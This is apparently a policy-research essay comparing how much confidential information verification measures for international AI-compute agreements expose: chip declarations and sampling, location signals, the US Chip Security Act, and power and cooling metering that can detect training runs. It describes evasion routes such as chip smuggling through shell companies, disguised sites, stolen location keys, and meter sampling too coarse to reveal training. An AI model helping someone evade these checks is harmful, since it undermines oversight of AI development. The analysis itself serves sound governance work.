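# Ranking AI verification measures by how much sensitive information they expose

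## What verifiers need to know and what developers keep secret

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep to its rules. States that limit their own development of artificial intelligence (AI) will want to know that their rivals have done the same, and the agreements researchers have drafted so far depend on such checks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that the United States and China lead a group of states in limiting the size of AI training runs. They made verification a key part of the plan because the parties do not trust each other. In July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, as Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recounts. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds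 such tools.

To prove compliance, a party must reveal information, some of which may be valuable to its rivals. According to Harack (2026) in *AI Verification*, states fear that other states will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, while companies fear that competitors will learn the insights behind their advantage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the same problem as a conflict between the need for enough evidence of compliance and the need for confidentiality to protect commercial and national security interests.

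*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes several cases of this conflict in older treaties. Inspectors who examine nuclear weapons at a military base may also learn about the base's capabilities and vulnerabilities. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared they would disclose details of his security apparatus that foreign powers could use to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, and one main reason is that effective checks would give inspectors access to civilian biotechnology firms and their trade secrets.

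The prover is the party that must show it complied, and the verifier is the party that checks. The prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier may be a rival government or a third party. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, takes both terms from computer security.

### Making a frontier model

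A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Its main ingredients are data, algorithms and compute (the hardware that carries out the calculations). The developer gathers text and other media and chooses their proportions, called the data mixture. Its engineers write code that sets the model's architecture (how its internal calculations are arranged) and the procedure it learns by.

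In the training run that follows, thousands of specialised chips linked by fast cables process the data for months. A language model typically learns by predicting the next fragment of a text. After each batch of predictions, the code compares them with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to bring the next predictions closer. The weights at the end of the run make up the finished model, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run it. Running a trained model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a customer's question, is called inference.

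The size of a training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP.

### Three example rules

A cap on training compute prohibits any party from training a model with more than an agreed number of operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes such a cap among its policy goals because the size of a training run is sometimes a proxy for the resulting system's risk. The verifier needs to know the total number of operations used, or at least have good reason to believe that it stays under the cap.

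A state might promise that a particular data centre will run only inference, so that existing services can continue while new training stops. The verifier needs to tell inference from training.

*"The deployed model is the one that was tested."* This rule guards against a developer submitting a harmless model for testing and then deploying a different one. The verifier needs to know that the tested and deployed weights are identical. Amodo lists close equivalents of this rule and the inference-only rule among the claims that verification tools might one day support.

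The compute cap requires proof that no run exceeded the limit, and the inference-only rule requires proof that no training took place. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can easily demonstrate something it has but may need to supply large amounts of evidence to show that something does not exist. Because compute is finite, every chip-hour that the prover can account for in permitted work leaves less room for a hidden violation. However, the prover must then show something about all its permitted work, including work unrelated to the treaty.

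Compliance with the tested-model rule is a positive claim, which a very small disclosure can in principle support. For example, a cryptographic commitment is a short string computed from a file. It lets someone show later that the file hasn't changed, without revealing its contents. The verifier still needs assurance that the string was computed from the weights the chips were running.

The same rule can also be checked in intrusive or mild ways, so exposure has to be judged for each measure. To confirm that a site runs only inference, a verifier could examine the programs on its chips. Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative that needs no access to code. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Answers to users are short and would still get through, but the much larger updates that chips exchange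 during a big training run would not. The verifier would have to inspect and monitor the wiring but would learn little about the models.

### The secrets at stake

| Secret | What it covers | What a rival gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware efficiency | The share of its chips' peak speed that a developer really uses (utilisation), and the engineering behind it | More training from the same chips |
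| Architecture | The arrangement and size of the model's internal calculations | A working design without the failed experiments |
| Data mixture | The sources of the training data and their proportions | A recipe, and knowledge of which sources are worth acquiring |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Methods that yield more capability from a given amount of training compute | Stronger models on the same budget |
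| Unreleased capability | What a model can do before the public has seen it | Early warning of a product or of a military advantage |
| Customers' work | Prompts, documents and outputs that pass through inference | Secrets belonging to third parties |
| Weights | The numbers that make up the trained model | The model itself, without the cost of training it |

A treaty that caps training compute makes secrets about algorithmic efficiency more valuable. Once no developer may exceed the cap, better methods become one of the main remaining ways to get ahead.

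Baker and colleagues distinguish declarations of compute use from declarations of compute ownership. A declaration of use would contain an AI laboratory's core intellectual property, its weights and algorithms, which give their holder a direct economic benefit and perhaps eventually a strategic one. A declaration of ownership gives the locations and contents of data centres, which are less directly useful to a competitor. An enemy could use this information to choose military targets, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases despite the same danger.

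Some writers think developers overrate how sensitive parts of the list are. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges companies to publish more about how training compute, data and architecture relate to capability. It argues that most or all frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry-level figures, so publishing them would hardly change the competitive balance. This is plausible for general trends, but it applies poorly to weights or customers' documents, which a rival does not have just because it is good at the same work.

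The verifier also has secrets to protect. A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge. Harack also warns that a prover who sees the test in advance can train a model to pass it while defeating its purpose.

### Measuring exposure

The exposure of a measure is what the verifier learns from it beyond the yes-or-no answer on compliance. Let X be the prover's secrets, Y the reading that the verifier receives, and R(X) the compliance answer, which depends on the secrets. Exposure is then

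I(X;Y | R(X))

In information theory, this is the conditional mutual information between the secrets and the reading, given the answer. It measures how much the reading would still reduce the verifier's uncertainty about the secrets if the verifier already had a trustworthy yes or no. The unit is the bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to a question with two equally likely outcomes.

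Suppose a treaty caps training compute at 4 units. A developer has used a whole number of units from 1 to 8, and the verifier considers each number equally likely. With eight equally likely possibilities, the verifier has three bits of uncertainty about how much compute the developer used.

- A bare "complied" or "did not comply" removes one bit and leaves four possibilities. Since this is the answer itself, exposure is zero.
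- The exact figure removes the other two bits as well. Exposure is two bits.
- A figure rounded into bands (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8) also settles the question, at an exposure of one bit.
- A statement that the figure is odd or even exposes one bit too, and tells the verifier nothing about compliance.

Rounding works here because the cap falls on the border between two bands. If the bands were 1–3, 4–6 and 7–8, the verifier could not tell from a reading in the middle band whether the developer had complied. The odd-or-even statement shows that a measure can be both intrusive and useless.

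The measure comes from the theory of private computation, where a standard puzzle asks how two millionaires can find out which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. Klauck's *On quantum and approximate privacy* uses essentially the same quantity to measure what two parties reveal when they compute something together. *Multi-Party Protocols, Information Complexity and Privacy* (2016) restates the condition for zero exposure as a requirement that, whenever two sets of secrets give the same answer, the observer must have the same chance of seeing any given record of the exchange. In the toy example, a developer who used 1 unit and a developer who used 4 would have to look identical to the verifier.

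A sealed computer that took in the prover's records and output only "pass" or "fail" would meet that condition, provided that nothing else leaked. Harack and colleagues call the ideal version verifiable confidential computing, and they accept that no real system will be perfect. Preventing all leakage may also take a lot of resources. Klauck studied a relative of the millionaires' puzzle in which the two parties learn the smaller of two numbers and who holds it. The number of messages grows exponentially with the length of the numbers if nothing may leak, but far more slowly if a tiny leakage is allowed. Data centres are very different from this puzzle, but the result is a reason not to insist on zero exposure before knowing what it would require.

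The formula is limited because Klauck's players follow the protocol honestly and only try to learn what they can from it, whereas a state under a treaty may lie. A prover who simply announces "we complied" exposes nothing but doesn't prove it, so low exposure counts in a measure's favour only if the measure also catches cheating.

The result also depends on what the verifier already knew. If its intelligence service already has the exact figure in the toy example, reporting that figure reveals nothing new. Noahpinion's argument about industry-level figures is essentially a claim of this kind, and it is hard to check because states rarely disclose what their spies have found.

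Mutual information is also an average, so it can hide rare but large leaks. For example, one reading of a secret file of 1,000 random bits might always disclose the first bit, while another discloses the whole file one time in a thousand and nothing otherwise. Both leak one bit on average, but a developer would worry far more about the second. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) makes the general point that the average suits a channel that people use many times, but is a poor fit when an adversary receives only one output or a few. One alternative measures how much a reading raises the chance of guessing the secret correctly. Broader versions score each guess by how much the adversary would gain from it.

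### What a count of bits leaves open

Four further questions decide how much a given exposure matters.

How sensitive a disclosure is depends on what the recipient can infer from it. A single number that completes a calculation can reveal more than a log containing millions of bits of timestamps. For example, if a rival knows how many chips took part in a run and how fast they are, then learns the total compute and the number of days, it can work out the developer's utilisation by division.

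Some information is easier to carry away than others. The weights of a large model fill an enormous file, but an algorithmic secret may be short enough to remember. Much also depends on whether a person or a program does the inspecting. Harack observes that human inspectors notice many things around them and can recall them later. Engineers can write a program that retains only the result, and both sides can check every byte of it beforehand.

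Sensitive information varies in how long it keeps its value. News of an unreleased model loses most of its value on launch day. A training method stays valuable until competitors discover it or move on to something better. A data centre's address is useful to a military planner for as long as the building stands.

The harm from exposing sensitive information depends partly on whether a neutral agency or a rival's intelligence service receives it. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency, a third party, checks nuclear activities on behalf of many states. Baker and colleagues define a leak as unauthorised access, and they treat narrow access for the sole purpose of verification as authorised. Exposure includes both kinds of access, because a verifier who reads a document with permission still learns what it contains.

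### How existing surveys sort the measures

Researchers have catalogued ways of checking AI agreements several times, usually with some other question in mind than how much each one reveals.

Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods by the access they require. Five are national technical means, which a state can use without the consent of the state it suspects: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers depend on access. The last two methods, chip location tracking and automatic reporting by chips, depend on rules about how manufacturers build the hardware.

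This order is sensible for a diplomat who wants to know what is possible before anyone has signed a treaty, but it shows little about how much sensitive information each method exposes. Energy monitoring and whistleblowers share a category, although energy monitoring yields only electricity figures and an insider could describe almost anything. Chip location tracking is in the category that demands the most cooperation from industry, yet it reveals only where the chips are. Exposure can also vary widely within a single method, as with data centre inspections, which range from cataloguing chip identifiers to reading the records of training runs. The paper acknowledges the problem and suggests that inspectors might receive enough access to rule out an unauthorised training run but too little to see what tasks the chips perform.

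Baker and colleagues arrange more than twenty mechanisms into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps, which record the data passing between chips
- analog sensors, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence activities

The mechanisms within a layer rest on similar assumptions, so a flaw that defeats one layer should not defeat the others. This makes the scheme useful for planning redundancy. Confidentiality was one of the criteria used to assess each mechanism, along with effectiveness, false alarms, security, speed and cost, but it does not determine which layer a mechanism belongs to.

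A layer's name can therefore give the wrong impression of its exposure, which depends on how much information comes out at the end and who receives it. Features built into the chips offer the fullest view of what those chips do, yet the verifier might receive only a "pass" or "fail", which leaves little room to extract anything else. The sensor layer is less mild than it sounds because its full form also involves checking declared work on a separate trusted cluster, and the prover's models and data must enter that cluster. Interviews have no technical filter on what comes out, so their exposure depends on the questions asked and the discretion of the people in the room.

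Two surveys from 2026 classify verification measures by criteria other than how much the verifier learns. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals by whether they keep monitored chips within the rules, bring new chips under monitoring, or find hidden ones. It assesses only technical feasibility and leaves aside commercial and sovereignty frictions, where most objections to exposure arise. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) groups verification methods by whether their assurance comes from oversight, proof or infrastructure.

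The Oxford report comes closest to an account of exposure. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between showing and concealing information the transparency-security tradeoff, and they say its severity depends on three things. The first is how sensitive the information is. The second is how specific it is, since a mechanism that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else might involve no tradeoff, which is the zero-exposure case. The third is what a rival can already learn by its own means, because a state loses nothing by disclosing what foreign intelligence services have already collected.

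These factors do not include how portable a secret is or how long it lasts, although the report does discuss delayed verification as something states could negotiate. The report mainly classifies agreements, from sharing knowledge to regulating weapons, and does not rank individual measures by what they disclose. It also concentrates on state secrets, and predicts that a mechanism good enough to reassure militaries and intelligence agencies could in most cases protect companies as well. That is probably right for a well-sealed computer. It is less obvious for measures that let some information through, because states and companies guard different things. The report notes that an army may refuse to reveal where its chips are, but a business may mind that much less and care a great deal about anyone learning how it trains its models.

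## Chip counts, chip locations and facility declarations

In a declaration of AI hardware, a state would list each data centre above an agreed size, with its address, owner, chip models and quantities, power capacity, and network links to other sites. These entries show how much computing the state could do and where, without describing any AI model. Most other checks depend on them, since a verifier cannot account for the work of chips it doesn't know about.

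| Entry | How a verifier can check it | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Satellite images, visits | A possible target for attack or sabotage |
| Owner | Company registers, financial records | Business ties, or a state project behind a private name |
| Chip models and numbers | Sales and customs records, serial numbers, location signals | Total capacity and suppliers |
| Power capacity | Grid records, images of substations and cooling equipment | Room for expansion |
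| Network links | Inspection of cables, telecom operators' records | Which sites could work together |

### Checking the list

Large data centres are hard to hide from above. Wasil and colleagues note that commercial satellites can make out details smaller than a metre, which could be enough to identify specialised cooling units and movements of equipment, and that infrared images could pick up the chips' heat. A state might respond by building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or disguising the site as another energy-intensive facility such as a power plant. Even a good image of an undisguised site doesn't show which chips are inside. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to evaluate what states have told it and to plan inspections, and AI verifiers could use them in the same way.

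A verifier can compare the declaration with a total from sales and customs records. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because advanced chips come from a few companies that a verifier could monitor. They would record each chip at a known starting point, such as the factory, and track it from then on, in effect creating a registry of chips.

The weak point of sales records is resale, because they identify the first buyer, who may no longer have the chips. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald says smugglers usually get American chips into China through a shell company, which imports them legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them on. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei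 used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the manufacturer TSMC.

Inspectors can check whether declared chips are still at a site by sampling serial numbers. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 elsewhere. If inspectors pick 300 entries at random from the list and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only 100 chips are gone, the chance falls to about 26%. Inspectors would also need to pick chips from the racks and look them up in the list, in case the site has more than it declared. Because smugglers relabel chips, a cryptographic identity stored inside the chip is better evidence than a printed number.

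Sampling exposes little because inspectors only need to see the chips they have picked. The prover could withhold the full list of serial numbers by giving inspectors a cryptographic commitment to it and revealing only the sampled entries. Scher and Thiergart also suggest security cameras to make sure declared chips do not leave the facility. Cameras would also record staff, visitors and new equipment, unless the parties agreed to point them only at the exits and loading bays.

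In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to the "periodic" inspections in a US bill because a site with advance warning can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

### What follows from a chip count

The number of chips sets a limit on how much training a site could have done:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (roughly that of Nvidia's H100 for 16-bit calculations), would carry out 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation. Over ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it could complete about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about thirty times as much as the largest training runs of 2024.

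A cautious verifier would not rely on the assumed 40% utilisation, because at full utilisation the same chips would reach 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Many chips also run faster with less precise numbers, so the verifier should use the highest peak speed that is practical for training. The resulting ceiling is loose, but the prover does not have to reveal its real utilisation.

A loose upper bound on compute may be enough for small sites. If a treaty capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP, a site with 3,000 of these chips could not reach the cap within a year even at full utilisation. The site with 100,000 chips could reach it in 29 days at 40% utilisation, so the verifier would need other evidence of what those chips were doing.

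Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so verifiers may have to monitor fairly small data centres. This is why the declaration should include network links.

The same calculation shows how much an error in a registry matters. If manufacturers' records show a million chips sold into a country and the country declares only 900,000, the missing 100,000 could complete the 3 × 10^26 FLOP run in the example. Some may have broken or left the country, but the state would have to show that.

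A chip count doesn't reveal how the developer used the chips. The example site might have trained one huge model or hundreds of small ones, or spent the whole period answering customers' questions. The developer could have used any architecture, data mixture and training methods that the hardware supports. A rival that learned the count would know the developer's budget but would still have to work out its methods.

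### What a declaration exposes

For a company, the most sensitive entries are those that reveal its plans and business partners. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, a site with 100,000 chips uses 140 megawatts. If the site's declared power capacity is 300 megawatts, a competitor can see that the owner has left room for more than 110,000 additional chips. Chip models and serial numbers reveal the supplier and sometimes the approximate order date, which could help a rival bargaining for the same supply.

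Many data centre owners rent their chips to others, so a list of tenants would expose companies that never agreed to an inspection. A verifier doesn't need the tenants' names to check a rule about total capacity, but probably does to check a rule about who may train which models. Even then, the owner could keep the list and show it to the verifier only when a question arises.

States worry more about disclosing where their facilities are. A declaration might reveal that a military or intelligence service has its own cluster, how large it is and where to strike it. A state may be especially unwilling to identify a data centre whose purpose its rivals have not guessed.

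Rounding chip counts would reduce exposure, but it can let sites hide chips. If every site rounds its count to the nearest 10,000, each can hold up to 5,000 undeclared chips, so twenty sites could hide up to 100,000. It would be safer to round only the published figures and give inspectors the exact ones, or to let a neutral agency add up the exact counts and report the total.

### What outsiders already know

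Much of this information is already public, at least in the United States. Developers apply for building permits and for air-quality permits for backup generators, and listed companies tell investors how much they are spending. The research organisation Epoch AI combines permits, company statements and satellite images in a public database of the largest AI data centres. It estimates a site's power capacity partly from the cooling equipment visible from above.

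In a country with public planning records, declaring that a large data centre exists would reveal almost nothing new. Declaring the exact number of chips, the models or the tenants would reveal new information, as would declaring small sites and halls rented inside larger buildings. Countries that keep planning records closed would reveal more by making the same declaration, so two states may disagree about whether exchanging identical declarations is fair.

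American developers also try to keep some facts out of the public record. Before discussing a site, a company may ask local officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which can cover the company's name and the size of the project. These agreements became a subject of political dispute in 2026. Public Citizen's *The Secret Data Center Buildout* links the secrecy to public hostility. The consumer group says that seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities and that the technology companies know this. It wants states to stop what it calls an abuse of the agreements.

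The dispute shows that a site's address and owner can be sensitive for reasons unrelated to rival AI developers. A company may fear a local campaign or a rise in land prices more than it fears a competitor. These secrets are mostly short-lived because construction is visible. State laws against the agreements would make these facts public earlier, so a treaty declaration would add less. Where the agreements remain legal, a treaty would need national legislation to ensure that nobody can use them to withhold information from inspectors.

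### Location signals from the chips

A chip can also help to prove where it is. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares several methods and rates this kind the most promising. Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because, according to Transformer, the signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

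No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a message to a chip and receives the reply 4 milliseconds later, the message can have travelled at most 600 kilometres each way. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away than it is, but cannot make it seem closer.

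The exception is a stolen key, which Scher and Thiergart regard as the main security problem because anyone who extracted it could have another machine answer from the permitted place.

Estimates of the accuracy of location checks differ. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the checks, puts it at about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of 20 miles at best from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Either is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but may not show which of several neighbouring data centres it is in.

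This imprecision limits exposure. The verifier learns the chip's identity and rough location, but nothing about the data it processes. However, the check doesn't show who is using the chip, and a customer in China can rent one in Malaysia over the internet.

The equipment is cheap compared with the chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide. Transformer quotes $25,000 per server per year, so 500 would cost $12.5 million a year. Nvidia would also have to update the chips' built-in software.

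A location check can expose much more if it is part of a larger tool. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and can confirm their identity and location for US export audits. Converge Digest reports that it also collects utilisation, memory bandwidth and power draw, which reveal much more than location does about the work a chip is doing. Nvidia has published the code of the program that gathers the readings, so operators can see what it collects. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said whether US officials will receive any of the data outside audits. A treaty could avoid the extra exposure by requiring a separate program that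 reports only identity and location.

### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee later approved it 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed. The Act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

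The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the method. CBO (2026), the budget office of Congress, lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. These differ greatly in how much they expose. A legal attestation, which is a signed statement from the company, reveals the least, but the verifier has to trust the company. A location tracker provides independent evidence but reveals roughly where the chip is. An audit provides the best evidence but requires the company to let an outsider into the building.

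According to Rehman, the version the House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department a year to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original. It would also allow the department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. It would be a ready-made registry, but a single government would hold it and it would cover only exported chips.

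In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. Its decision to require foreign customers to use Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that the requirements are infeasible, at least for recent chips. Voltgrid News reports that only Nvidia's two latest chip generations support the signed reports the tool relies on.

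### Chinese objections

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged risks of "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors and no kill switches, which would let someone disable them remotely. Transformer connects the Chinese concerns with the American proposals to track exported chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill rules out any reading that would require a kill switch.

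These assurances answer only part of the objection. A Chinese buyer would still depend on software that an American company writes and can update, and would have to trust that future updates added no new functions. The location records could also go to the US government, while China would receive nothing comparable about chips in America. Transformer also notes that foreign customers who distrust tracked chips may turn to Huawei, and American location checks would then cover a shrinking share of the world's computing.

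A treaty could remove the one-sidedness by applying the same check to both countries' chips, using landmark servers they run jointly and software both can examine. Chinese manufacturers would have to build the function into their own products. The check still would not work at sites that keep their chips off outside networks, as military sites often do. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to on-site audits for these places, so the most secretive sites would have to admit inspectors.

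## Electricity and cooling readings from a whole site

A site's declared power capacity is the most electricity it could use. A meter at the grid connection shows how much the site is using, so a verifier can tell a busy site from an idle one without access to any of its computers. The verifier can own the meter and seal it against tampering, so they don't have to trust the operator's hardware.

### From the chip to the meter

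Electricity enters a data centre through transformers and switchgear, then passes through uninterruptible power supplies, whose batteries bridge short outages, to the racks of servers. Inside each server, smaller power supplies lower the voltage to what the chips need. Every step loses some energy as heat, and a separate branch powers the pumps, fans and chillers that remove that heat. The meter at the entrance records the electricity used by the servers, the cooling equipment and these losses as a single total.

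To separate computing from overhead, engineers use a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total energy entering the site ÷ energy used by the computing equipment

Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364*, operators measure a site's total electricity use at the entrance, including any backup generators, and the computing share at the uninterruptible power supplies.

Suppose a site with 100,000 chips draws 140 megawatts, and its overhead is 20% of its computing power. Its PUE is 1.2, so:

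140 MW ÷ 1.2 ÷ 100,000 chips ≈ 1.17 kW per chip

This figure includes each chip's share of the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment around it. A verifier who did not know the PUE, but assumed it was between 1.1 and 1.4, could only narrow the figure to between 1.0 and 1.27 kW.

If anyone can buy the chip, the reading gives the site's load. Suppose tests on the same servers show that they draw 0.3 kW per chip when idle and 1.3 kW at full load. A site drawing 1.17 kW per chip is then at (1.17 − 0.3) ÷ (1.3 − 0.3), or 87% of the range from idle to full load.

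Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that total energy use only weakly constrains estimates of how much computing the chips did, because the energy per operation varies widely with the type of calculation. Power readings are therefore weak evidence that a developer has kept to a cap on training compute, and a rival can learn little from them about the developer's utilisation.

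The reading is more sensitive if a company designs its own chips and keeps their power use secret. If a rival knows from another source that each chip sustains 10^15 FLOP per second, it can divide by 1,170 watts to get about 850 billion FLOP per second per watt. This ratio largely determines what the chips cost to run and how much computing a given grid connection can support. A site that mixes several kinds of chip exposes less, because the division gives only an average.

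Real servers seldom reach their rated power. For *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured Nvidia H100 chips at the National Laboratory of the Rockies. A chip drew 72.5 watts when idle and 696 watts in a stress test. They then used power profiles from real AI jobs to simulate a site with 10 megawatts of computing equipment. Even with every server occupied, the site's simulated power draw peaked at about 7.3 megawatts. A verifier who compared the meter reading with the equipment's rated power might wrongly conclude that a quarter of the chips were idle or missing.

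### What heat and water add

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so the cooling system gives a second estimate of the same load:

heat removed = coolant flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

The pumps must move about 2,800 litres of water per second to carry away the 117 megawatts of heat from the example's computing equipment, if the water warms by 10 °C. Cooling readings are a useful check on the electricity meter because an undeclared generator or a second cable could bypass the meter, but the heat would still have to leave the building.

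Water consumption is better evidence of the cooling system's design than of the chips. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site that removed all its heat this way would use more than 4 million litres a day. A site with dry coolers, which work like car radiators, may use almost none at the same load. The verifier needs to know the design before it can infer anything about the load from a water bill.

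Other cooling data reveal more about the site's design. EU data center operators must report the average temperature of the fluid leaving the computer rooms, the target temperature of the air entering the equipment, the refrigerants they use, and the amount of heat they supply for reuse. Unusually warm fluid suggests that liquid cooling reaches the chips directly, which suggests densely packed racks.

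These details have commercial value because better cooling leaves more electricity for computing. With a PUE of 1.1 instead of 1.2, the example site could run about 9% more chips on the same connection. However, cooling data expose little about the chips' work because water and buildings store heat, which blurs changes that last only seconds.

### How often the meter reports

The exposure from an electricity meter depends heavily on the interval between readings.

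| Interval | Readings per year | What becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 12 | Average load and the site's growth |
| A quarter of an hour | About 35,000 | Daily and weekly demand; the start, end and interruptions of long runs |
| Half a second | About 63 million | The rhythm of training |

At a constant 140 megawatts, the site would use about 100,000 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month. If the bill showed half as much, the site might have run half its chips all month or all its chips for half the month. A series of bills would show when the owner filled a new hall, which a competitor may already be able to see from satellite images.

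Electricity suppliers commonly meter large customers every 15 minutes, so they often have these readings already. The readings can reveal when a site's users are active. Vercellino and colleagues simulated an inference site minute by minute, using published records of demand on Microsoft's cloud service. The site's power use rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower at weekends. A competitor with such readings could watch a new product gain users, or guess which part of the world those users live in. A large training run would instead draw fairly steady power for weeks, so its start, end and any long breakdown would stand out.

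The daily pattern doesn't reliably separate inference from training. In the simulation, it faded as the site became busier, because the servers were fully occupied for much of the day. The meter also gives only a rough idea of customer numbers. When one server ran Meta's Llama-3 70B language model, power levelled off at about 2.8 kilowatts with 25 requests per second, although the server could produce more text at higher request rates.

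In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange their results, drawing less power during the pause. This cycle repeats about once a second, so it shows up in readings taken several times a second but not in quarter-hourly averages.

Vercellino and colleagues took readings every tenth of a second while fine-tuning a language model (training it further on new data) on up to 64 H100s, and found swings consistent with this cycle. The swings grew in proportion to the number of servers, whereas independent fluctuations would have partly cancelled out. A rhythm shared by thousands of chips is therefore more likely to show up at the site's meter.

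### Detecting training from the site's meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a verifier could use this rhythm to check compliance with an inference-only rule. They simulated the power draw of a data centre running one dominant workload, which accounted for 90% of the peak AI power, and eight small background training and fine-tuning jobs. The dominant workload was inference, as declared, in half the simulations and a large training run in the rest.

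In the simulated training runs, the chips calculated for 55–80% of each cycle and drew about 30% less power for the rest. The runs ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second. The rate also drifted within a run, because every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow them all.

The drift defeats simple tests. A detector that looked for one fixed frequency found 98% of the runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% with a slight drift and 23% with a larger one. The researchers therefore adapted a method that engineers developed to follow a moving sound in sonar recordings:

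1. Split five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, compared with the typical strength in that frame.
3. Find the sequence of frequencies, one per frame, that stays on strong fluctuations without large jumps.
4. Raise an alarm if the sequence scores above a threshold.

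The score of a sequence is:

score = (total strength − penalty for jumps) ÷ number of frames

Strength is measured on a logarithmic scale, and each step of 1/16 of a cycle per second subtracts one point from a sequence's score. The method picks the sequence with the highest score, which a computer can find without trying every possibility. Inference also makes the power fluctuate, but requests join and leave the queue irregularly, so no single frequency stays strong for long.

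The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of the five-minute periods without a large training run would cause a false alarm. When the operator did not try to hide the training runs, the method detected at least 96% of them, and all of them when drift was small or moderate. A theoretical benchmark that used the exact average spectrum of each workload detected every run at every level of drift, so a better detector could gain at most four percentage points.

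The meter can be fairly simple, but it must take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second was just as damaging, because the high and low halves of a one-second cycle cancel out. Equipment between the chips and the meter must also preserve the rhythm. Some sites may install batteries to smooth their demand on the grid, and there the verifier would need a meter between the chips and the batteries.

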